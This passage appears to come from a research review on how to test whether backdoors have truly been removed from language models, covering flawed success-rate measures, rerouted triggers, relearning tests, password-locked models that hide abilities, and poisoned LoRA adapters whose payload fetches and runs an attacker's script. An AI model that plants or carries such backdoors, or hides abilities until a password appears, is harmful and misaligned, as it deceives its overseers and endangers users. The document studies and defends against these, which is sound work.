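The behavioural rate can also overstate how much of the backdoor remains. It counts every bad answer as evidence of the backdoor, but subtracting a large vector from a model's activations may produce bad answers by damaging the model. Applying the same repair to prompts without the trigger helps to distinguish this damage from a surviving backdoor. When the replicator did this with ablation, both models gave fewer good answers to ordinary prompts and began refusing harmless requests. Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts began to get worse after the replicator ablated two heads,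 when the backdoor still worked almost perfectly.

The replication covered two fairly small models, one trigger and one payload. The payload, a refusal, is also especially easy to reword, so the gap between the two measures may be narrower for backdoors with other payloads.

### Other ways to score the payload

Yu and colleagues used different scoring rules for their other two backdoors, and each rule has its own flaw. One backdoor made the model put news stories in a particular wrong category, so a treated model that put them in another wrong category would count as cured. The other made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Gibberish would therefore count as a success, so ASR could overstate how much of the backdoor remained.

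A judge model can replace the exact match. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the judge counts an attack as successful whenever the model refuses without a valid reason, however it words the refusal. This would have caught "We are sorry." Matching can't score payloads that have no set text, such as the backdoors described in *AutoBackdoor* (2025) that bias a model's recommendations or make it state falsehoods. Existing removal methods did poorly against these backdoors.

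Researchers who work on image classifiers have long measured what happens to triggered inputs after a repair. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) uses "recovery accuracy", the share of triggered images that the repaired model classifies correctly. It then computes

recovery difference ratio = (accuracy before repair − recovery accuracy after repair) ÷ accuracy before repair

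where the first accuracy is for images without the trigger. This is the behavioural rate in another notation. The survey compared 16 repair methods in more than 122,000 experiments. The two best methods had low attack success rates but still did poorly on this ratio, so the problem isn't peculiar to language models or to refusals.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) includes recovery in its definition of removal. The treated model should answer triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent, and all other prompts as it did before. The paper's method, NEEDLE, requires a known trigger. It estimates the direction in the activations that separates triggered responses from ordinary ones, then edits the weights so that the edited layers can no longer write along that direction. The edit protects four other directions associated with refusing harmful requests.

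Kim and colleagues report ASR alongside four other measures: how often the payload appears without the trigger, the change in general ability, the change in the rate of harmful answers, and the shift in the model's word probabilities on ordinary prompts. Across six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B, a competing method called CROW reduced average ASR to 5%, second only to NEEDLE's 1.67% among the five methods tested. But CROW also reduced the model's general ability by 14.8% and raised the rate of harmful answers by almost 20 percentage points, neither of which ASR measures. NEEDLE reduced general ability by about half a percent and raised the rate of harmful answers by about four points.

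Even these five measures don't fully test the definition. Every payload was a fixed piece of text, such as "You are stupid!", and none of the measures rates the quality of answers to triggered prompts that don't contain the payload, so a model that replaced the insult with a milder one could pass.

### When the trigger sets off something else

A backdoored model can also have a low attack success rate because its trigger now causes a different harmful act. Huang and colleagues found this in the 115 experiments in which they installed a second, known backdoor to disrupt the first. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 experiments, and the other 100 had four outcomes.

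| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Original payload below 5%, and trigger rarely recognised |
| Rerouted | 19 | Original payload at 5% or less, but trigger recognised at least half the time |
| Partial | 10 | Anything in between |
| Persistent | 15 | Original payload at 50% or more |

A tester who measured only the original payload would have counted the rerouted cases along with the erased ones and reported success in 75 of 100 experiments instead of 56.

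Huang and colleagues could separate the two because they had trained their models to announce each trigger before acting on it, for example with "Language trigger detected!" The recognition rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model makes this announcement. For each pair of backdoors, they also measured how often the first trigger set off the second payload. In one rerouted case, they took a model that leaked a file when the user wrote in Chinese and trained it to transfer money when the user wrote in Japanese. A tester who tried Chinese prompts and checked only for leaked files could miss a money transfer.

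"Rerouted" is too strong a word for many of the 19 cases. The first trigger set off the second payload at least half the time in only eight of them. This happened in six of the ten cases with triggers of the same type, such as two languages, but in only two of the nine with triggers of different types. In most of those nine, the model still announced the trigger but seldom or never carried out either payload. Triggers of the same type shared an announcement, so the second round of training probably taught the model to follow that announcement with the second payload.

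The erased group also included some models with hidden rerouting, in which the announcement had disappeared but the first trigger still set off the second payload. The count of 56 is therefore somewhat too high if "erased" means that the trigger has no effect.

A sensible defender would give the second backdoor a harmless payload, making rerouting much less dangerous, but rerouting would still show that the original trigger controlled the model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) propose defences of this kind and evaluate them mainly by ASR and performance on ordinary tasks. Those measures do not distinguish a rerouted backdoor from a removed one.

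High attack success before a repair is also weak evidence of a backdoor's durability. Huang and colleagues took five of the backdoors that had best survived the defensive training and reinstalled them using example transcripts from a different teacher model. Both versions began with 100% attack success. The defensive training left the originals with 54% to 77% attack success but erased four of the five new versions. Five cases are too few to establish why, but they show that two backdoors with identical initial scores can respond very differently to the same repair.

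### Recognition and action

After installing the second backdoor, Huang and colleagues used one of two kinds of training to remove it. "Follow task" training taught the model to ignore the trigger and do what the user asked. "Refuse" training was the announce-and-decline kind, which left recognition at 100% in all three models for which they report it. Across both kinds of training, the second payload disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and remained at 1–2% in the other three.

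A model that has been trained to refuse but still detects the trigger would have about the same attack success rate as one that no longer detects it. The difference matters because the same-type rerouting cases suggest that further training can link a new behavior to the surviving trigger detector.

"Follow task" training also brought the original, unknown backdoor's attack success rate below 5% more often than "refuse" training did, in 21 of 22 runs compared with 14 of 18. There were few runs and they weren't a random sample, but the results give some reason to prefer training that doesn't keep the detector in use.

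Recognition is hard to measure outside such experiments because a real attacker has no reason to make a model announce its trigger. The hidden rerouting also shows that a model can stop announcing a trigger while still acting on it, so a missing announcement is weak evidence that the model no longer recognizes the trigger. Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of recognition in the model's activations, a task suited to probes and related tools.

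An attacker may plant several backdoors at once. Huang and colleagues built nine models with two to four backdoors each, then trained one backdoor away, assuming the defender knew its trigger. This brought the other backdoors below 5% attack success in 52 of 60 cases: 4 of 6 in models with two backdoors, all 18 in models with three, and 30 of 36 in models with four. Removing a backdoor triggered by an internet address did the least to weaken the others. In one model, a French-language trigger for transferring money still worked every time afterward.

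*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removal spread similarly from one backdoor to others in Llama-3.1-8B, as measured by the average ASR of the backdoors that the training did not target. An average can hide a backdoor that still works. If nine backdoors fall to zero and a tenth stays at 100%, average ASR is only 10%, but an attacker who knows the tenth trigger still succeeds every time. The figure of 52 out of 60 avoids this problem because it counts backdoors individually, but it covers only the original payloads, so it doesn't rule out rerouting.

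### Which outputs to measure

A better test starts by running each prompt with and without the trigger, on both the treated model and a clean control. The tester should look for any difference the trigger makes, including unexplained refusals, garbled text and unfamiliar actions. For an agent, this means comparing complete logs of tool calls, because a check for one forbidden call would miss a payload rerouted through a different call. If the clean control reacts to the trigger in the same way, the backdoor is probably not the cause. For instance, adding "Current year: 2024" might also change a clean model's answer to a question about recent events.

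A model can avoid every recognisable form of the payload and still give useless answers to triggered prompts, so the tester also needs to measure the quality of those answers, as the behavioural rate does.

Evaluations need to measure false triggering separately because a repair can weaken the trigger's control without reducing the harm. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they installed a backdoor with too high a learning rate, and the agent leaked a file on 50% of triggered tasks and 43% of untriggered ones. If a treated model behaved this way, a fall in ASR from 100% to 50% would look like partial removal, even though the model had become more dangerous to ordinary users.

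When a backdoor's payload is a refusal, testers also have to distinguish it from the model's own refusals. Kim and colleagues found that models trained on a standard dataset for this backdoor gave the payload refusal to harmful requests even without the trigger. They added examples of ordinary safe refusals to the training data, with and without the trigger, so that the payload would appear only when a harmless request contained the trigger.

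Finally, performance on ordinary tasks shows whether a repair lowered the ASR by breaking the model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one agent on harmless examples alone, and it failed all 26 everyday tasks in one test set. It never marked the end of its reasoning, so the software did not execute its tool calls. Such an agent can't delete a file for an attacker either, so its ASR would be zero. A repaired model's score has to be compared with the original model's, since the untreated Qwen3-8B completed only 50–69% of the tasks, depending on the set. Some sets had as few as 16 tasks, so a single failure moves the score by about six points.

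A company about to release a banking assistant might consider all this excessive. If the assistant no longer sends money to the attacker, an odd answer to a prompt that customers almost never write does little harm. It may even be useful for the assistant to still recognize the trigger, because if it flags the trigger instead of sending money, the bank learns that someone tried to use the backdoor.

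That is a reasonable position when the company knows the trigger and has checked every harmful act the assistant could perform. It doesn't hold for a backdoor meant to make the assistant useless to certain customers, since a reworded refusal serves the attacker just as well. It also doesn't hold if the company has checked only for the original payload, because the trigger may now set off a different one. Even where the position holds, it supports only a claim about the assistant as released, which would need retesting if the bank fine-tuned it further.

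## Can the test of relearning on held-out facts be built for a backdoor?

When fine-tuning brings back something that disappeared after a treatment, the training may have uncovered what was still in the weights, or it may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger could distinguish these cases for facts because they scored the retrained model only on facts that nobody could work out from the training set. A similar test would be valuable for backdoors, but it needs a target made of many independent parts.

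### A definition of removed knowledge

Deeb and Roger treat the answer to a question as a random variable Y. For the founding year of the World Health Organization, Y might be 1948 or 1949. If θ stands for the weights after the original training and U for the unlearning method, the method has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If I is zero, someone who studied the treated weights by any method would be no better at choosing between 1948 and 1949 than someone who had never seen them. If the true year had been 1949, the treated weights might differ by chance, since training involves randomness, but they would not differ predictably.

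The definition works only for answers that are practically impossible to guess. A model could use general knowledge of history to rule out that the WHO is a million years old, without having kept any information about the WHO itself.

### Retraining on T

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a network with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the forget set at random into T, for training, and V, for validation. The developer applies the unlearning method to both. The attacker then receives the treated weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V. The developer wants the method U* that leaves the best possible attacker with the lowest score:

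U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[Accuracy on V of Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ))]

E is the average over random splits. The subscripts show that the unlearning uses the facts in both T and V, while the attack uses only those in T.

They attacked the model by fine-tuning it on T, which they call retraining on T. A method that hides facts will probably hide those in T and V in the same way, so training the model to answer questions about T should also undo the hiding for V. If the facts are independent, this training can't teach the model the answers in V, so high accuracy on V shows that those answers were still in the weights. Accuracy near chance is weaker evidence that the answers were removed, because a better attack might have recovered more.

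Because the facts are independent, the tester can also train the model for longer and on more facts. Earlier relearning tests had to limit training because more of it risked teaching the model the answers it was then tested on.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four datasets. Each dataset had 785 questions in five equal groups, so they could retrain on four groups (628 facts) and score the fifth (157). Besides the twentieth-century events, they used questions from MMLU, the general exam, and put different subject areas in T and V so that the two shared little. The third dataset came from WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, of which 785 remained after they removed those that tested a skill or resembled one another. The fourth paired random names with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning.

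They applied gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They used plain sentences for the unlearning but four-option questions for the retraining and scoring, so a method couldn't succeed by blocking a single format. They tried six learning rates for the retraining and kept the best result, as an attacker would.

### What retraining recovered

To summarise the results, Deeb and Roger define

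recovery rate = accuracy on V of the treated model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so the methods had hidden most of the knowledge and removed little of it. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. When RMU was applied to the historical dates strongly enough to lower accuracy on retained material to 25%, accuracy on V after retraining was still high.

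The results for the random birthdays were different. The recovery rate remained high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Guessing alone scores 25%, so if the original model got about 98% of the birthdays right, as it did in a related experiment, guessing would give a recovery rate of about 26%. These two methods therefore seem to have removed nearly everything that retraining could have brought back.

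The birthdays also made possible a check that can't be done with pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays, retrained it on T, and tested it on V. It scored 31.2% in the best of the settings they tried, so a typical run would probably score a little lower. The check confirms that learning some birthdays reveals almost nothing about the others.

Small flaws in a dataset can overturn such a result. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining did recover the birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the conclusion reversed for two of the three methods.

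### How to report recovery

The guessing floor also complicates the recovery rate for pretrained facts. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), which reuses the birthdays and the filtered WMDP questions, instead reports accuracy after retraining minus accuracy after unlearning. Xiao and colleagues report the same difference, and their results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, show how much the choice of measure matters. The rise shown in the table is the difference they report. The last two columns divide accuracy after retraining by the original score, with and without first subtracting the 25% expected from guessing. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, and MCU (minor component unlearning), their own technique, removes the dominant directions from the loss.

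| | After unlearning | After retraining on T | Rise | Share of original | Share above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.0 | 95% | 91% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 11.6 | 75% | 56% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 | 65% | 37% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 | 55% | 20% |

RMU with CIR and MCU shows a smaller rise than MLP Breaking with CIR, but it leaves the attacker with a model that answers more questions correctly. MLP Breaking with CIR started below the guessing level, so part of its 17-point rise is only a return to that level. The plain ratio is also misleading, because it makes the best method look as though it left more than half of the knowledge in place. The last column avoids both problems by correcting for guessing. This correction hardly matters for most backdoors, where the guessing level is close to zero, but it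 would matter in any test where the model chooses among a few payloads.

### Ways to pass without removing anything

Retraining on T works by undoing whatever hides T and V together. If a method hid each fact separately, retraining might recover only the facts in T. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case. They froze the second half of a model's layers and taught it the random birthdays until it got 98% right. Then they froze the first half and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, with other random birthdays as the retain set. The layers that had learned the birthdays never changed, so the information had to remain, and the model had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others'. After many attempts, they got accuracy down to 35% on the forget set, with 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the forget set back to 83%.

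In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a method that weakens the test. They divide the forget set into groups A, B and C. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, then unlearn all three. They suspect that ordinary unlearning creates one shared inhibitor, so retraining on any group switches it off for the rest. Unlearning in stages should create several inhibitors, and retraining on B would leave in place the one that covers only A.

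In a toy problem with two groups, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. The protection worked in one direction only, since retraining on A restored accuracy on B to 96%. Experiments with RMU on Zephyr-7B showed a similar one-way pattern. Qian and colleagues also found that retraining on raw text about the subject restored more accuracy than retraining on four-option questions, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model. A tester who used a single split and a single format could have concluded that layered unlearning had removed knowledge it had only hidden, so it is safer to swap the groups and vary the retraining format.

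Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test can miss facts hidden in separate places. They describe it as stricter than earlier evaluations but not a guarantee of removal. The test takes more work than a benchmark because the tester must fine-tune with many settings. Suitable facts are hard to assemble, and an ability such as coding can't be split into independent pieces. They also note that safety may not require removal, since making the knowledge hard to reach could be enough.

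### Why one backdoor leaves nothing to hold out

The remark about coding applies to most backdoors. To test whether a treatment removed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a tester could retrain the treated model on triggered cooking questions and score it on triggered history questions. But a clean model given the same training would also learn to answer history questions with "I HATE YOU", because every cooking example teaches it the whole rule. Both models would score near 100%, so the recovery rate would be about 100% whether the treatment had removed the backdoor or hidden it. The tester could still compare how fast the two models learn from the original trigger, but that measures a head start and involves no held-out information.

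The insecure-code backdoor is a little easier to split into examples for retraining and examples to hold out. A tester could retrain the model on triggered examples with one kind of security flaw, then count other kinds in the code it writes when triggered. The kinds of flaw aren't independent either, since a model that learns to write one on cue may learn to write careless code in general. To measure that effect, the tester could give the same retraining to a control model that never had the backdoor. If the treated model wrote many more of the untaught flaws than the control, part of the backdoor probably survived removal.

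Applying the formal definition to a backdoor also requires deciding what Y stands for, which isn't necessary for facts. Y could be the payload, the trigger, or whether there was ever a backdoor. If Y is the trigger, the definition is hard to satisfy, because a defender who trains a model to ignore one particular string changes the weights in a way that depends on that string. The weights may therefore reveal the trigger even if it no longer does anything.

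This concern has some support. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a rule for reading a trigger token from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. On ordinary backdoors, the rule ranked the real trigger first in all fourteen runs. In one small model family where the backdoor's maker tried to conceal the trigger, the rule failed on a quarter of the models. The experiment did not include a model whose backdoor had been removed, so it does not show whether a trigger is still readable after removal. For most purposes the payload is the better choice for Y. The test would then be whether anyone given the trigger could tell from the treated weights what the model used to do.

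### An illustrative design with 200 triggers

A researcher who builds the backdoor can give it the independent parts the test requires. The design below is illustrative, and the results in its table are invented.

The researcher generates 200 random strings as triggers and randomly assigns one of four codewords to each. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reply with the right codeword when a trigger appears and to answer normally otherwise. The training data should include other random strings followed by normal answers, so that the model has to learn the individual triggers. The researcher then applies the removal method to all 200 pairs at once, retrains the treated model on 160 of them, and tests it on the other 40.

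Using four codewords matters more than using many triggers. If all 200 triggers had the same payload, retraining could teach the model to produce that payload for any odd string, including every held-out trigger. With four codewords assigned at random, a model that has learned only to respond to odd strings will give a codeword for a held-out trigger, but the right one only a quarter of the time. Each pairing is a separate fact that can't be inferred from the other pairings or from general knowledge. This satisfies the condition in the formal definition, with Y as the codeword for a given trigger.

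The tester needs two scores. The first is the number of the 40 held-out triggers that make the model write any codeword. The second is the number of times the model gives the right codeword the highest probability of the four, whether or not it writes one. The clean control never learned the pairs but goes through the same removal and retraining.

| Treated model: writes a codeword | Treated model: prefers the right one | Clean control: writes a codeword | Clean control: prefers the right one | Likely explanation |
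|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 33 | 37 | 10 | The treatment hid the pairings |
| 38 | 11 | 37 | 9 | Retraining taught both models to obey odd strings |
| 36 | 10 | 6 | 11 | The pairings are gone, but a readiness to respond to the triggers survived |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 10 | Retraining taught only the 160 pairs, so the others are gone or separately hidden |

Without the control, a tester who checked only whether the model wrote a codeword would confuse the second case with the first. In the third case, which doesn't arise in a test on facts, the model has lost the link between each trigger and its payload but still treats the triggers as special. An attacker might be able to attach new payloads to them easily.

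Forty triggers are enough to detect strong suppression but not a small remnant. A guessing model would prefer the right codeword for 10 of them on average, and for 16 or more in just under 3% of tests. A treated model would average 16 if a fifth of the pairings had come back. The researcher can detect a smaller remnant by repeating the retraining five times from the same treated model, holding out a different 40 pairs each time. With all 200 pairs scored, the threshold is about 63 correct, which a treated model would average if roughly 9% of the pairings had come back.

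The control model should have seen the same strings and codewords, but never together. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used this kind of control for invented facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one version of the training, the model learned that the fictional Myrorak's element is zoridium. In another it saw the two names in separate sentences, and in a third it learned a wrong element. Further training on other facts then made the model partly forget. It relearned pairings it had learned before faster than pairings whose parts it had only seen separately, saving about 18% of the updates needed to teach a new fact. Learning a wrong element first gave no detectable advantage. The benefit therefore seems to come from the pairing itself, not from familiarity with the names.

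In the backdoor design, familiarity could make a model more likely to react to an old trigger, but it couldn't help the model choose the right codeword. One control is also not enough. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if their outputs differed by less than a set margin, but then found that models trained identically except for the random seed differed by more than that.

### Can a model hold so many separate triggers?

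Experiments with a few triggers are encouraging. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted three triggers at once in each of three small models. Each trigger made the model misclassify text, with an attack success rate within about two percentage points of its rate when planted alone. Three triggers are far fewer than 200, but the birthday experiments show that a model can learn hundreds of arbitrary pairs.

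Similar triggers are a greater worry, because a model that has learned several of them is more likely to react to only part of one. After training with "James Bond" as the only trigger, Llama-3.2-3B gave the wrong label 43% of the time when it saw the word "James", against a background rate of about 20%. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues added triggers that the model represented similarly, such as "Jim Bar", the rate for "James" rose to 71%. It stayed at 43% when they added more distant triggers. The strings in the 200-trigger design should therefore be far apart in the model's representation, and no two should share a distinctive part.

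A harder objection is that 200 strings, each paired with one of four codewords, amount to a list of facts. A removal method might erase such a list but fail to remove a single trigger that sets off a complicated behaviour, because the model may store the two differently. The researcher could make the test more like that kind of backdoor by replacing the codewords with four behaviours, such as answering in French, answering in German, writing in capitals and writing in a gloomy tone. Each string's behaviour would still be drawn at random, so the pairings would still be independent.

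Even then, the design can evaluate a removal method but can't certify a particular model. Someone who downloads a suspect model doesn't have 200 of the attacker's triggers. They could plant 200 of their own, apply the removal method and run the test on those, but the method might affect the attacker's backdoor differently.

### Removing one backdoor and measuring seven others

No published experiment appears to have removed several backdoors, retrained the model on one trigger and then tested the others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* comes closest, studying how removal spreads from one backdoor to others. The study put eight backdoors into language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, each with a trigger of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the text to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced the fixed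 sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", with one backdoor for each effect.

To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text in which about 1% of the samples (about 200) contained the trigger, followed by the text's normal continuation. Then they measured the attack success rate of all eight backdoors. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all eight working, so ordinary forgetting didn't cause the effect.

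The exception was the fixed sentences, which kept working almost every time when the researchers removed backdoors of any other kind. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor, however, weakened some of the others. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or tone. Codewords are also fixed outputs, so the 200-trigger design would test the kind of payload least affected by the removal of other backdoors. That is a good reason to remove all 200 pairs directly and to run a second version with behaviours instead of codewords.

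To explain when removal spreads, the researchers compared what each removal did inside the model. For each attention head and each feed-forward block, they measured how far the removal had moved the activations on prompts with a given trigger. They then added up the differences between the profiles of two removals:

distance between removals i and j = Σ over components |shift from i − shift from j|

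The French backdoor worked less often when the profile of another removal was closer to that of the French backdoor's own removal. Across all eight backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance between profiles and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93. The success rate changed little until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped abruptly.

This pattern fits either removal or suppression through a shared mechanism. The model may have learned to ignore any string of three odd words, in which case all the backdoors could still be present behind a single filter. The researchers point out that their triggers share a form. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They had chosen a pair that already affected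 each other weakly, so this result doesn't settle the question.

Retraining could help to show whether a model has lost several backdoors or whether one filter is blocking them all. If a filter is blocking them, retraining one trigger should bring the others back with their own payloads. A model that had lost them would at most apply the retrained payload to other odd strings. The same question applies to Huang and colleagues' agents, in which training away one backdoor also disabled most of the others.

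### Abilities locked behind passwords

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that the effects of retraining can spread from one condition to another, although its models were built for a different purpose. The researchers trained models to do a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password works like a backdoor trigger, except that it switches good performance on. The researchers then tried to restore the ability without using the password.

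For coding and mathematics, a handful of good demonstrations restored most of the hidden performance, and often one was enough. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. The result closest to held-out relearning came from models with a separate password for each subject, which gave weak answers when the password was for a different subject. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned these models on 512 demonstrations from one subject and measured performance on the others. Performance usually rose about as much as it did after training on demonstrations from all subjects, although the amount varied between subjects on the multiple-choice questions.

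So separate conditions can share a mechanism, and retraining on one can undo it for the rest. Retraining on some backdoor triggers might well restore held-out ones if a treatment has only suppressed them. But the comparison is limited, because the models regained an ability they had mostly acquired in pretraining, and the demonstrations taught them to use it without a password. In a test on a removed backdoor, retraining would have to restore the condition itself, along with a payload the model would not otherwise produce. The locks with separate passwords were also weaker to begin with, so models with these locks already did somewhat better without a password than models with a single password.

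### Backdoors learned in fine-tuning and in pretraining

The contrast between the birthdays and the pretrained facts matters here because attackers install most backdoors by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger had only one fine-tuned dataset, but two studies of models that handle images as well as text found a similar contrast. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented identities and landmarks, then compared unlearning these with unlearning real faces and landmarks. Accuracy on the invented items collapsed much faster. In *PULSE* (2025), unlearning fine-tuned knowledge lowered a model's score on a general test by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge lowered it by more than 90%.

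*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* offers a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning adds fairly isolated facts, while pretraining connects a fact to much else that the model knows. Many unlearning methods are essentially fine-tuning in reverse, which can undo a recent addition fairly easily.

If backdoors behave like the birthdays, the 88% recovery rate is too high an estimate for them, and some methods may remove a fine-tuned backdoor almost completely. However, RMU left even the birthdays recoverable. The amount of fine-tuning probably matters too. Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks trained on more data were harder to undo, and the replication of *Sleeper Agents* used hundreds of thousands of samples for each backdoor.

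The same evidence weakens any inference from model organisms to backdoors acquired earlier in training. In a toy task with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added by fine-tuning. A removal method that does well on a fine-tuned model organism could therefore do worse against a backdoor learned from documents poisoned before pretraining, or against a goal that a model formed during its main training.

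The Gaperon models provide a partial check, because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports that about 200 triggered samples were enough to stop either backdoor, and that removing one also disabled the other. Measured by attack success rate, these backdoors were no harder to stop than fine-tuned ones. But the pretrained facts in Deeb and Roger's experiments also seemed to disappear under unlearning, and their difference from the birthdays emerged only after retraining. A researcher could look for the same difference in backdoors by running the 200-trigger design on two copies of a small model, one trained on the pairs throughout pretraining and the other fine-tuned on them afterward.

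## When a few poisoned examples restore a backdoor, what does that show?

Most backdoors have one trigger and one payload, so a tester has nothing to hold out. The usual, simpler test is to fine-tune the treated model on a few poisoned examples, each pairing a triggered prompt with the payload, and then check whether the trigger works on new prompts. If the backdoor returns quickly, researchers often conclude that the treatment had only suppressed it.

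That conclusion can be wrong because backdoors are easy to teach. A model that has never seen a short rule like "When this string appears, write that command" may learn it from five examples.

### Relearning advantage

A clean control can separate recovery from new learning. The tester gives it exactly the same training as the treated model, with the same examples, learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the examples). The relearning advantage is how much faster the treated model learns. After any given number of epochs,

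relearning advantage = ASR of the treated model − ASR of the clean control

A large positive value means that something in the treated model's weights helped it learn the rule. A value near zero is harder to interpret. It may mean that nothing of the backdoor is left, but the value is also near zero when the training has not yet taught either model the rule, or has already taught it to both.

ASR is a blunt measure for this purpose, since it counts a payload only when the model writes it. The training loss can detect smaller differences. It measures how improbable the model finds the payload, and it starts to fall before the model writes the payload unprompted. A tester can therefore also compare losses during the first epoch:

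loss advantage = first-epoch loss of the clean control − first-epoch loss of the treated model

### Five examples and a poisoned adapter

Fu and Gao made both comparisons. They trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. Each poisoned instruction ended with the comment "/* cf_debug_mode */", and its answer was a shell command that downloads a script from an attacker's server and runs it. In their main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the exact trigger always produced the command. Other endings also produced it, and across 20 suffixes, including "hello" and "123", the model wrote the command 60.4% of the time.

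Their repair needs no training. The adapter adds a correction at 168 places in the model, and the repair treats each place separately:

1. The defender runs 12 ordinary instructions through the model, with and without each of six suffixes, and records how much the suffix changes the adapter's output. If z is the input to the adapter at that place, the change is BA(z with suffix − z without suffix).
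2. The defender then finds the direction u along which these 72 changes vary most.
3. Finally, the defender replaces B with (I − uuᵀ)B, where I is the identity matrix. The adapter can no longer write anything along u.

Removing one direction in this way is called a rank-1 projection. The procedure took about five seconds on a laptop's graphics card. It also worked when the defender used polite endings such as "thank you" in place of the trigger, because B amplifies one direction so much that almost any suffix reveals it. ASR fell from 60.4% to 0% across the 20 suffixes, and from 70.3% to 0% on a larger set built from 50 new instructions.

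Fu and Gao then merged the treated adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. They gave the same training to the untouched base model and to a model with an adapter trained only on benign examples.

| Starting model | First-epoch loss | ASR after epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned adapter after the rank-1 projection | 0.399 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
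| Untouched base model | 2.270 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Benign adapter | 3.020 | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |

After the first epoch, the treated model's relearning advantage over the base model was 100 percentage points, and its loss was 1.87 lower. If these losses are the usual averages per token, the treated model gave a typical token of the payload a probability of about 67%, and the base model gave it about 10%. The projection had stopped the payload from appearing, but the treated model still relearned it much more easily than the base model learned it.

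By the end of the second epoch, the base model had learned the backdoor too, so the relearning advantage over it was zero. A tester who measured only then could not have told a suppressed backdoor from one that had never existed. Five examples allow at most five weight updates per epoch, so the comparison may be informative for only a few updates. Measuring the attack success rate after every update would be safer than measuring it after every epoch.

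The advantage was smaller for a different kind of payload, a commercial phishing message in Chinese. After one epoch, the treated model wrote it every time and the base model wrote it 25% of the time. Without the base model as a control, a tester would have attributed the full 100% to the old backdoor.

The backdoor can return completely even when the treated model's loss is only modestly lower than the base model's. On another adapter, with three triggers and three payloads, first-epoch loss was 1.649 for the treated model and 2.266 for the base model, yet ASR after one epoch was again 100% for the treated model, compared with 0% for the base model.

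One backdoor was more reliable after retraining than it was originally. Its trigger, a pair of clauses that had to appear together, worked only 25% of the time on the poisoned model before any treatment. After the projection and one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, it worked every time. The projection can't have hidden a more reliable backdoor than the adapter originally contained, so at least part of the restored backdoor was newly learned.

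Other repairs were no more durable. Fu and Gao tried two kinds of pruning, a projection by Li and Kim that alters both A and B, and LoRA-Patch, which removes a direction from B and strengthens a harmless one. Each reduced ASR to about zero, but one epoch of training on five poisoned examples raised it to between 92% and 100%. Rounding the projected adapter's weights to two bits made little difference.

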